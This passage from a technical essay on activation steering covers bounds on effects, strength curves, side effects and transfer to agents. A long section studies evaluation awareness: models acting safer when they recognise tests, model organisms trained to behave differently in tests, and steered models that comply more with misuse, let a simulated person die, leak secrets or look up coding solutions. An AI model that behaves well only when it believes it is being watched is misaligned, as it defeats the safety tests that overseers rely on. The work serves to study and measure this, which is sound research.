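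The team can narrow the range without steering the model on the other prompts. A company usually has logs of its ordinary model, so it may already know how often that model agrees with false claims on those prompts. As before, a baseline of 30% puts e between −0.30 and 0.70. Knowing the baseline, whatever its value, halves the width of the overall range from 0.40 to 0.20.

| What the team knows or assumes about the other 20% | Effect there | Overall effect |
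|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| The baseline is 30% | −0.30 to 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| Steering does not lower agreement | 0 to 1.00 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| Both of these | 0 to 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Steering does not lower agreement, and works no better than on the tested prompts | 0 to 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.30 |

If the other prompts already exist, running a few of them is better than relying on any of these assumptions. With 100 randomly chosen prompts, each run once with the vector and once without, the 95% margin on e is about 13 points, which adds only about 2.6 points of uncertainty to the overall effect. The bounds are for prompts the team can't run, such as private ones or ones users haven't written yet.

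### Inputs that move the opposite way

"Steering does not lower agreement" can mean that it doesn't lower agreement on any prompt, or that it doesn't lower average agreement over a group of prompts. The table requires only the second, weaker claim.

Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the claim about single prompts is false. They steered two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of strength. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets these made up almost half. In some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, and the average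 slope described neither.

Clusters like these can also undermine the weaker claim. If steering raises agreement by 40 points on half of the tested questions and lowers it by 20 on the rest, the average effect is an increase of 10 points. But if the untested prompts mostly resemble the questions on which agreement falls, e is negative.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) looked for signs in the training pairs that a vector would steer unreliably. All seven kinds of training prompt it tested gave a positive effect on average, but the vectors often moved individual answers the wrong way. Across 36 datasets, Braun found two properties that predict which behaviours steer reliably: how closely the activation differences of the individual pairs agree in direction, and how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector.

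Two sets of pairs can have the same average difference even if the individual differences vary much more in one set than in the other. In two dimensions, a set with differences (3, 0) and (3, 0) has the average (3, 0), and so does a set with (3, 4) and (3, −4). Adding (3, 0) reproduces the whole change in the first set, but in the second it misses a component of length 4 in each pair, which is more than the added vector's length of 3. A team can check for this variation before steering, but it can't tell from the check which prompts will shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction.

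Group averages have held up better. Tan and colleagues also applied vectors from ordinary prompts to prompts with an added instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one setting tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the effects were smaller on average. Vectors tended to carry over less well when the added instruction had already changed the unsteered model's behaviour. That correlation was weak (−0.26 and −0.46), but it suggests that vectors may work less well where a model behaves unusually.

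In November 2026, Raj tested larger changes of subject by applying sycophancy vectors built from questions about language research to political questions, and the reverse, across four models and both directions of steering. The average moved the intended way in 14 of 16 cases, clearly in nine. Hallucination vectors moved answers the intended way in seven of eight cases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The assumption that the average effect isn't negative therefore held in 21 of 24 cases, but the effects shrank. Where a sycophancy vector clearly worked in its own domain, it kept a median of 46.5% of its effect after the change of subject. If the invented team's vector kept the same share, e would be 0.14 and the overall effect 0.27.

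These newer results make the weaker assumption more credible than it looked in 2024. They are averages, so they don't overturn the finding about single inputs.

### From one strength to another

The team knows that the model agrees in 30% of responses at strength 0 and in 60% at strength 1. To estimate the rate at other strengths, it has to know or assume how agreement changes between and beyond those two points.

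| Assumption | Agreement at strength 0.5 | Agreement at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| More strength never lowers agreement | 30% to 60% | 60% to 100% |
| Agreement rises in a straight line | 45% | 90% |
| The log-odds rise in a straight line | 44.5% | 84% |

A straight line in percentage points and a straight line in log-odds give nearly the same result at half strength, but differ by six points at double strength. At strength 3, the first gives an impossible 120% and the second gives 95%. The choice between them matters little inside the tested range, but matters more the further the team extrapolates beyond it.

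The assumption that more strength never lowers the behaviour fails once steering damages the text, even though it looks safer than either line. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical analysis, describes a favourable range of strengths in which the probabilities of unrelated tokens start to fall while those of the target concept still rise. Beyond that range, the quality of the text declines. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports tests at strengths from 1 to 20, with automated evaluators scoring each response for the target trait, coherence and relevance. The trait score rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero. For most personas, the overall trend in the trait score was downward, so a team that reported only the trend would conclude that the vector suppresses the trait it was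 built to produce. A minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

The response to steering can fall abruptly as strength increases. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered OLMo-2-7B and recorded a response of 0.995 at strength 30 but −0.005 at strength 43, by which point the text was no longer coherent. Anyone who had tested only up to 30 and assumed that increasing the strength never lowers the response would have predicted at least 0.995 at 43.

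The table's range of 60% to 100% at strength 2 is credible only if the text is still coherent at that strength, and the team has to run the model there to find out. The range of 30% to 60% at half strength is easier to defend, because the team can check the text at the strengths on either side.

### One vector, four tasks

A change in strength can also change what a vector does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks, only one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

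The experiments test two ideas that Hewitt takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The first is that a longer vector means more of the same feature, and the second is that the sum of two vectors means both features are present. If these ideas held for every direction, lengthening a vector could never switch the model to a different task, and adding a "formal" vector to a "brief" one would always produce text that is both.

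Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the entries until the outputs fit the tasks. Such a search, with a separate goal for each strength, can find very unusual directions. Averaging activation differences involves no such goals. The experiments therefore show that these directions exist in ordinary language models, but not how often an average difference is one of them.

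Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that trained vectors are less natural than average differences, arguing that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while doing less harm to the text. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the average difference as the model's own feature. It answers the point about frequency less well, because a vector selected for switching tasks is a poor guide to vectors that weren't. Hewitt concedes that some directions may be truly linear, and that someone may yet define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

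The invented team therefore has to test whether its particular vector produces a steady response to strength. The direct evidence on average-difference vectors is fairly reassuring at moderate strengths. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built such vectors for 67 behaviours in three models. They tested the vectors that worked, using five strengths within the range where the text did not degenerate, and found only minor departures from a straight line. Sums of vectors warrant more caution, which is another reason to run the deference and warmth vectors together, as in the crossed design.

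### How strength shifts the odds

Bigelow and colleagues' formula for the log-odds, mentioned earlier for its treatment of additivity, also predicts what happens at new strengths. It describes the model's behaviour as a contest between a target persona and the default one. Steering changes the starting odds, and every example of the persona in the prompt adds evidence for it:

log-odds = b + aα + gNᵏ

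Here b is the starting log-odds, α is the strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers fit a, b, g and k to the data. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

The formula implies tipping points, where the persona becomes more likely than not. Suppose b is −4, a is 2, g is 0.5 and k is 0.5. Without steering, the tipping point comes at 64 examples, since 0.5 × √64 = 4. It drops to 16 examples at strength 1 and to four at strength 1.5. A strength that seems harmless on a short prompt can therefore push the model past its tipping point on a longer one. Across their datasets, Bigelow and colleagues predicted these tipping points with a correlation of 0.97.

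The correlation of 0.98 for held-out probabilities comes from predicting the probabilities at some strengths from those at others, so it mostly tests interpolation within a range. The range was −3 to 3 for three personas, including a psychopathic one, and −1.5 to 1.5 for two with nihilistic views. The pattern did not hold at larger strengths, and steering had no clear effect in a few other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

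The formula can also estimate the effect on the untested 20% of prompts. A fixed shift in log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. In the invented experiment, the odds of agreement go from 3:7 to 6:4, a factor of 3.5. The same factor would take a prompt from 5% to 16%, from 50% to 78%, or from 90% to 97%. If the baseline on the untested prompts is 5%, then e is about 0.11 and the overall effect is about 0.26. Without the formula, the same baseline would only place the overall effect between 0.23 and 0.43.

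This precision depends on the vector shifting the log-odds equally on all prompts, and Tan and colleagues' results are evidence against this for individual questions. The gap between two answers' logits is the log-odds of one answer over the other, so an equal shift would give every question the same slope. Tan and colleagues found slopes of both signs. This is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' results, which were fitted to averages over many questions, because an average can follow a smooth curve even if few of the questions do. The formula is a reasonable guide for a large, varied group of prompts but a poor one for any single prompt.

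### The same vector in chat and in agents

Researchers usually choose a steering vector's strength in single-turn chat, but many models are then used as agents, which call tools and read the results over several turns. Earlier work compared the two settings by dividing a vector's effect in the agent by its effect in chat, at a single strength, and labelled each model an amplifier or an attenuator. Pinto ran the same vectors, which either induced or bypassed refusals, at many strengths in both settings, usually with about 200 items per model and task.

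| Model and aim | Strength for half the effect, chat | Strength for half the effect, agent | Agent effect divided by chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |

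In all five cases, the agent setting amplifies the effect at some strengths and weakens it at others, so the label depends on the strength the researcher picked. The fitted curves level off at nearly the same height in both settings but climb at different strengths. The ratio between them is therefore extreme where only one has started to climb and close to 1 once both have levelled off.

Pinto recommends comparing the strengths at which each curve reaches half its height. This works only if the curves have the expected shape. In the OLMo case where the response collapsed, the fitted curve put the agent's halfway point 20 units above that of chat, while the raw data put it 3.6 units below. Pinto discarded the result, although it would have been the largest positive shift in the study. The shift in Llama is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero if the analysis leaves out the highest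 strengths.

Nobody can yet predict these shifts. Pinto preregistered a method for forecasting them, and it failed on new models. If the untested 20% of use consists of agents, the invented team can't use its chat result even as a rough guess for how they will behave at the same strength.

### What steering costs elsewhere

A strength that works on the target behaviour may do too much harm in other ways. Raj looked for the strongest usable setting in 56 cases, covering four models, seven behaviours and both directions of steering. Raj chose the layer by its effect on the target behaviour, then chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy within a limit on three benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. The unfavourable end of the 95% interval for each benchmark had to stay within that limit. Raj then tested each setting, unchanged,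 on new questions.

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable setting | Cases that passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average gain on the target behaviours was stable, at 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on these behaviours. Under the strict limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the allowed loss.

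Some of those failures are probably sampling error, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering corrects the answers to 2.5% of 1,500 questions and makes another 2.5% wrong, so it does no net harm. The 95% margin of error is then about 1.1 points, so the setting still fails a one-point limit. Testing on more questions would narrow the margin enough to avoid this.

Testing more questions from the same three benchmarks would not reveal losses on other tasks or text. With the settings chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 of its problems, and the drop was clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but an average loss of this size is hard to dismiss. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each next token, also rose by 6.6% on average, and it rose more where the added vector was larger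 relative to the activations.

There is a theoretical reason to expect weak steering to do little damage. Pinto cites a proof that, in a simplified model, the damage to the prediction of training text at first grows with the square of the steering strength. Halving the strength would then cut the damage to a quarter, while the effect on the target behaviour might fall by only half. A lower strength is therefore worth trying before giving up on a vector that does too much damage.

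### Forecasting side effects

Steering one trait can also change other traits, which benchmarks of ability don't measure. Ong and colleagues measured how steering towards each behaviour affected all 67 behaviours on their list, from concision to detecting harmful intent. They used 96 prompts, ranging from vague requests to borderline harmful ones, and generated 20 responses to each prompt for each steering vector. Another language model scored every response for every behaviour on a scale from 1 to 4. This required about 128,000 responses per model.

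Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. The tendency of vectors to make responses either more elaborate or more terse accounted for about 64% of the variation. Elaboration is therefore a good candidate for an off-target difference in almost any set of contrastive pairs, including the invented team's.

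The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, which researchers often use to guess at side effects, explained at most 19% of the variation in those effects. The best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture how side effects differ depending on which vector is used to steer. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

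Ong and colleagues' alternative needs only unsteered responses, about 1,300 to 2,000 per model. They use these to learn a map, W, that takes activations at the steered layer and predicts those a few layers later. For each behaviour, they also train a linear probe, r, that estimates the behaviour's score from the later activations. The forecast for a steering vector v is the product of Wv and r.

The layers between a vector and a probe can reverse the forecast. For example, the dot product of the deference vector (2, 2, 0) and a concision probe of (0.3, −0.2, 0) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which suggests that the vector makes answers more concise. But if the intervening layers halve the first entry and leave the second alone, Wv is (1, 2, 0) and the forecast is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the answers should become less concise.

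Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58%. Forecasts of the whole ranking of side effects were weaker, correlating with the measured ranking at 0.27 to 0.39, although two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 or higher.

The method also gives little information about the size of side effects. Averaging how strongly each behaviour had changed under other vectors was better at identifying the largest ones, but that requires having already steered the model many times. The invented team could use the method's forecast to choose about ten behaviours to score in its existing steered responses, which would require no further runs of the steered model.

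## Applying the method to evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it notices a safety test, the test makes it look safer than it is. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside tester declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

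Contrastive directions seem to offer a way around evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using Llama-3.3-70B's activations. A tester could therefore steer a model away from "test" and towards "deployment" (real use), then rerun the safety test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

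### What a model would do if it took a test for real

Write M(x) for the rate of misbehaviour that a tester observes in scenario x, and M(x, real) for the rate if the model took the same scenario for real use. The target effect is the average over scenarios of

M(x, real) − M(x)

Only the model's belief changes, so this is a concept-only effect. ("Belief" here means whatever internal state makes the model treat a situation as a test or as real.)

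This doesn't predict how the model behaves with real users, who send different prompts and can look like testers themselves. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on real users' conversations. In 9.5% of cases, its reasoning suggested that the user might be testing it.

A tester can bound M(x, real) without steering anything. Suppose that a model recognises 40% of test conversations as tests. It misbehaves in 0.5% of those and in 3% of the others, or 2% overall. If q is the unknown rate at which it would have misbehaved in the recognised conversations had it taken them for real, the overall rate would be

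0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × q = 0.018 + 0.4q

which is between 1.8% and 41.8%. As in the survey with missing answers, the width of the range equals the missing share, here the share of conversations that the model recognises.

That share is hard to measure. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases but identified the evaluation in 45.5% when asked afterwards. For its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the figures were 11.0% and 12.5%. The range for Opus 4.6 would be 2.3 percentage points wide by the first measure and 45.5 by the second. The larger figure may be too high, since the question could prompt the recognition.

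Some models comply with harmful requests more often when researchers steer them towards awareness, as described below, so it isn't safe to assume that recognising a test never makes a model behave worse. If that assumption held, q in the example would be at least 0.5%, and the observed 2% would be a lower limit.

### What else separates "test" from "deployment"

The prompts for the two conditions rarely change only the model's belief about whether it is being evaluated. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", which also differ in whether the model is talking to a human or a machine. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) uses two versions of harmful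 requests, one with plausible web addresses and one with obviously fake ones. These versions also differ in realism, and so in whether anyone could be harmed. In studies that compare benchmark questions with ordinary chats, the prompts also differ in topic, style and format.

Format alone can account for a classifier's apparent success. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. One learned from the usual contrast of benchmark questions and user messages. The other learned from a crossed design in which tests and real requests both came in benchmark format and in casual format. The table gives the share of prompts that each classifier labelled as tests:

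| Prompts | Usual contrast | Crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (test) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark (test) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages (real use) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions (real use) | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual classifier had learned to recognise the layout of benchmark questions rather than their formal tone. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone without that layout rarely caused it to misclassify them.

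The crossed classifier's success is harder to interpret. All the real requests came from one collection of chats and all the tests from other datasets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the collection. Its perfect score on the dialogue lines makes this more likely, because the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model.

Format may matter less in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether a prompt was a test and sorted the reasons the models gave. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons in models below 5 billion parameters, but about 60% in the two largest, which have roughly 12 to 14 billion.

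The researchers then took 200 prompts that each model confidently called tests and tried to change its answer. Steering alone succeeded in 27% of cases on average, editing the prompt in 48%, and both together in 71%. Steering worked on about 40% of prompts in the two largest models and on 16% to 24% in the three smallest. These figures measure how a model answers when asked whether it's in a test, which may differ from how it behaves during a test. The main results also have no random-direction control, so some answers may have changed simply because steering disturbed the model.

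### Model organisms with a known answer

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave if it mistook a test for real use, so nobody can check whether steering produces that behaviour. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model organism to write type hints in tests but not in deployment. Type hints are notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. They trained the model on documents describing this habit and others stating that a certain cue always means a test, then reinforced the habit in test settings.

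The finished model wrote more type hints in tests than in deployment. Steering made it behave in tests as it did in deployment, even with the cue present. Hua and colleagues had built the vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not have encoded the link between tests and type hints.

Donnelly and colleagues set a harder problem, with a model that recognises tests from ordinary cues and doesn't mention it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the reasoning about tests but kept the symbol. The researchers then tried to change how often the symbol appeared, both by adding a sentence to the system prompt and by steering with a direction from Hua and colleagues' pairs. These are some of the rates,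 in percent:

| Dataset | No change | Told "evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
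| WildChat (real users) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that vectors work less well than prompts is right for steering towards evaluation and for the comparison with "not an evaluation". But steering towards deployment reduced the symbol more than the word "deployment" did on all 14 datasets they tested. Steering towards deployment failed mainly on the knowledge, misconception and reasoning benchmarks, whose answer formats are strong cues, so the vector doesn't seem to override format.

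The "not an evaluation" sentence may not work on other models either. This organism had learned a rule about when to write the symbol, so the sentence could work as an instruction to leave it out. A model without such a rule might treat the sentence as a sign that it is being evaluated.

The same experiment shows that a direction can change a behaviour without detecting the state behind it. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict from activations which responses would contain the symbol, and scored each method by how often it ranked a response with the symbol above one without. Guessing would score 0.5. On activations from just before the reasoning began, the direction they had steered with had a median score of 0.485 across four datasets, and the best of three families of methods reached 0.717. A direction that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 also did about as well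 as guessing.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in ordinary models. Across six models, the correlation between a prompt's score along a test-awareness direction and the model's remarks about being tested stayed below 0.19. But when they steered four of the models towards evaluation, these remarks generally increased, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

A vector that makes a model organism act as if deployed might change only its behaviour and leave intact its recognition that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) splits the usual direction into one for recognising the context and one for choosing the action. In a model organism, steering with a context direction made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional increase in remarks about testing. The target effect requires a context direction, because an action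 direction would change the behaviour whatever the model believed.

The same paper tried nine ways of building a vector for Kimi-K2.5, a large open model. Of four strategies copied from Anthropic's reports, only "fiction versus real" changed awareness, and it also changed harmfulness. A new strategy could raise or lower awareness, but harmfulness fell at every strength. Unless harmfulness peaks at an intermediate level of awareness, something in that vector other than awareness must have reduced it.

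### Inhibiting awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using the method on a frontier model. Researchers subtracted four vectors, one at a time. Two came from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The third contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one simply having a conversation, and the fourth contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. As controls, the researchers used vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. They chose about the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible.

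In automated audits, where another model plays the user and looks for misbehaviour, only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a clear effect. Steering with it made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more than the unsteered Opus 4.5, though still less than Sonnet 4.5. The increase came mainly from cooperating with misuse and with harmful system prompts. In three scenarios that tempt the model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector, even where remarks about testing fell sharply.

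The audits identify a single value for each vector's effect, apart from sampling error, but not for the effect of evaluation awareness, because four vectors made for the same purpose gave different results. We can't determine from the audits alone whether the strongest vector removed more awareness or more of something else, such as caution.

Anthropic gives two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users. Both interpretations are compatible with the same target effect and differ only in their predictions about deployment. Donnelly and colleagues found that models suspected a test in real conversations too, which makes the second interpretation plausible, though some of those users may have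 been testing the model.

Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to check for awareness that the model doesn't mention. In the blackmail scenario, steering reduced this hidden awareness substantially, but the rate remained fairly high. The scoring rule may explain part of the remaining rate, because a response counted as aware if the oracle's description of any of 50 sampled tokens suggested a test. If each description had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 64% of unaware responses would be counted as aware. Activation oracles were also weak detectors in Donnelly and colleagues' organism, with a median score of 0.632.

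### An automated or a human grader

Models may also respond to who is judging them. In September 2026, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that a script would check its answer and in the other that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let a person die in a simulated workplace scenario. In text adventures, it killed and sought power more, but deceived and manipulated less. On 100 coding tasks, it tried to look up the solution 15 times when steered towards the script, 11 times without steering and 6 times when steered towards the human.

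Every prompt in these pairs mentions a grader, so the presence of a grader largely cancels out when they are contrasted. To study presence separately, the researchers compared each kind of grader with no grader. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which suggests they share a "someone is grading this" component. Steering towards the human grader reduced misbehaviour in the workplace scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase it. The researchers concluded that the earlier increase in misbehaviour came mostly from the automated grader and not from the loss of a human one, although results from the text adventures were less clear.

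Another researcher pointed out a further difference. In the original prompts, the script rewards correct answers while the human rewards overall quality. A crossed design with all four combinations separated the type of grader from what it rewards. After removing the part that these two directions shared, the researcher steered with each, and the table gives the rates of misbehaviour with each vector subtracted and added at strength 0.3:

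| Vector | Letting a person die | Leaking secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% and 84% | 34% and 92% |
| Type of grader only | 32% and 74% | 82% and 90% |
| What the grader rewards only | 22% and 92% | 38% and 92% |
| Random | 54% and 36% | 94% and 48% |

Both parts of the original vector affect whether the model lets someone die. Leaking depends much more on what the grader rewards than on whether it is a human or a script. But a random vector also changed the rate of leaking by 46 points, so leaking is very sensitive to disturbances unrelated to grading. One random vector can't show how large such changes usually are. We would need a few dozen to judge whether the 54-point change from the rewards vector is unusual.

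### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The evidence that awareness makes models safer is mixed, and in some models the effect seems to run the other way. Abdelnabi and Salem trained classifiers on passages of reasoning that did or did not mention a test, then edited the weights of three models along the resulting directions. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful tasks that named real institutions:

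| Model | Less aware | Unchanged | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

With 150 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about 5 to 8 points, so the smallest changes could be due to chance. The large changes differ in direction across models. Awareness appears to increase harmful compliance in QwQ and the DeepSeek model, but suppressing awareness doubles compliance in Qwen3. On two other datasets, the same edits changed how often the models mentioned tests but had no significant effect on whether they carried out harmful requests, perhaps because the scoring missed partial compliance.

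Whether evaluation awareness makes a model more or less likely to comply may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested by whether the model thought the test was of its ability to follow instructions or of its boundaries. In every steering condition, the model complied with requests more often after the first kind of remark, by 24 to 46 percentage points. The difference may not be causal, because the request itself probably influences which kind of test the model suspects. But it suggests that a single "awareness" direction mixes two beliefs that may have opposite effects, so its overall effect would depend on the proportion of each belief in the prompts used to build it.

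Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which inserting or deleting statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open models. But these experiments measure only the effect of the statements, and a model can recognise a test and act on that without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write type hints in tests. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about being tested. The gap in type hints between test and deployment was still 7 points in one model and 65 in a smaller one.

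Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, come closest to bounding the effect of awareness. They found neurons in QwQ-32B that behave differently in sentences about being tested, and fixed them at the level they usually have in other sentences. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests. Even on questions where it had never mentioned a test, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. When the researchers did the same to random neurons, the refusal rate on these questions was 54.5%.

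These neurons also push activations along a direction that promotes refusal. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention while leaving that push unchanged, and divided the fall in refusals into three parts:

- **The push towards refusal** accounted for 48% to 57%, depending on how many neurons they held fixed.
- **Responses that had mentioned a test** accounted for 4% to 10%, with intervals that include zero.
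- **Unspoken awareness and all other internal changes** accounted for the remaining 39% to 47%.

On this account, the two kinds of awareness together explain at most about half of the fall. This limit assumes that the other internal changes did not raise refusals, since that would hide part of the effect of awareness. It also assumes that the push towards refusal is separate from awareness. If recognising a test activates these neurons, and the neurons then promote refusal, the push is part of the effect of awareness, and awareness could explain much more than half.

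### Whether calibration carries over

A tester might use a model organism to measure how much of the effect of awareness a vector removes, then apply that figure to a real model. This estimate would be uncertain because the figure can differ greatly between benchmarks. In Donnelly and colleagues' results, which come from one organism and one vector, steering towards deployment removed 96% of the effect on HarmBench but only 9% on MMLU, taking "not an evaluation" as the baseline with no awareness.

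Suppose steering raises a real model's misbehaviour from 2% to 5%, and the vector removes somewhere between 9% and 96% of the effect of awareness. If behaviour changes in proportion and the vector has no side effects, removing awareness completely would raise misbehaviour by 3 to 33 percentage points. Using an organism dataset whose format resembles the real test's would narrow this range, since format seems to explain much of the variation.

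Side effects are a bigger problem, because a vector that weakened refusal as well as awareness could still pass Hua and colleagues' test perfectly. Refusal has little to do with type hints. In a safety test, the same vector would increase harmful compliance even if the model's awareness made no difference. A better model organism would behave differently in tests and deployment in a known way that matters to the tester, such as refusing more often in tests. Researchers could pair it with a second organism that recognises tests just as well but refuses equally often in both settings. Steering should change how often the first organism refuses, but not the second.

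Awareness that arises in ordinary training may also work differently from a trained rule. Feng and colleagues compared Olmo 3 models from different stages of training and found that remarks about tests became much more common after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Heidari and colleagues found that the awareness direction hardly changed after the first stage of post-training, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but that steering along it in the smaller Olmo model had a larger effect at each later stage. If the same direction can have different effects in successive versions of one model, a steering strength calibrated on a model organism is unlikely to be right for a model with a different training history.

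If a vector works on a model organism, that is therefore good evidence that it can reach the representation of being tested. If it fails, there is good reason to discard it. In either case, a tester can't apply the measured numbers to Claude or Qwen without further assumptions.

| Effect | What the data determine | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a test score when a given vector is added | A single value, apart from sampling error | Only more runs |
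| Gap between test and deployment in a model organism | A single value for the settings that researchers run | Only more runs |
| How often a model recognises a test | A range, from the rate of sincere remarks up to 100% | Detectors that work on several organisms |
| How a model would behave if it took a test for real | A range as wide as the share of tests it recognises, and wider if that share is uncertain | Pairs that cross belief with format, realism and type of grader, and organisms with the same kind of behaviour |
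| Share of a fall in refusals due to awareness | At most about half in QwQ-32B, if the push towards refusal is separate from awareness and no other change raised refusals | Finding out whether recognition itself activates the push |
| How a model behaves with real users | Nothing beyond the logical limits, if the data come only from tests | Samples of real conversations, including ones that make the model suspicious |

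## Applying the method to honesty and character traits

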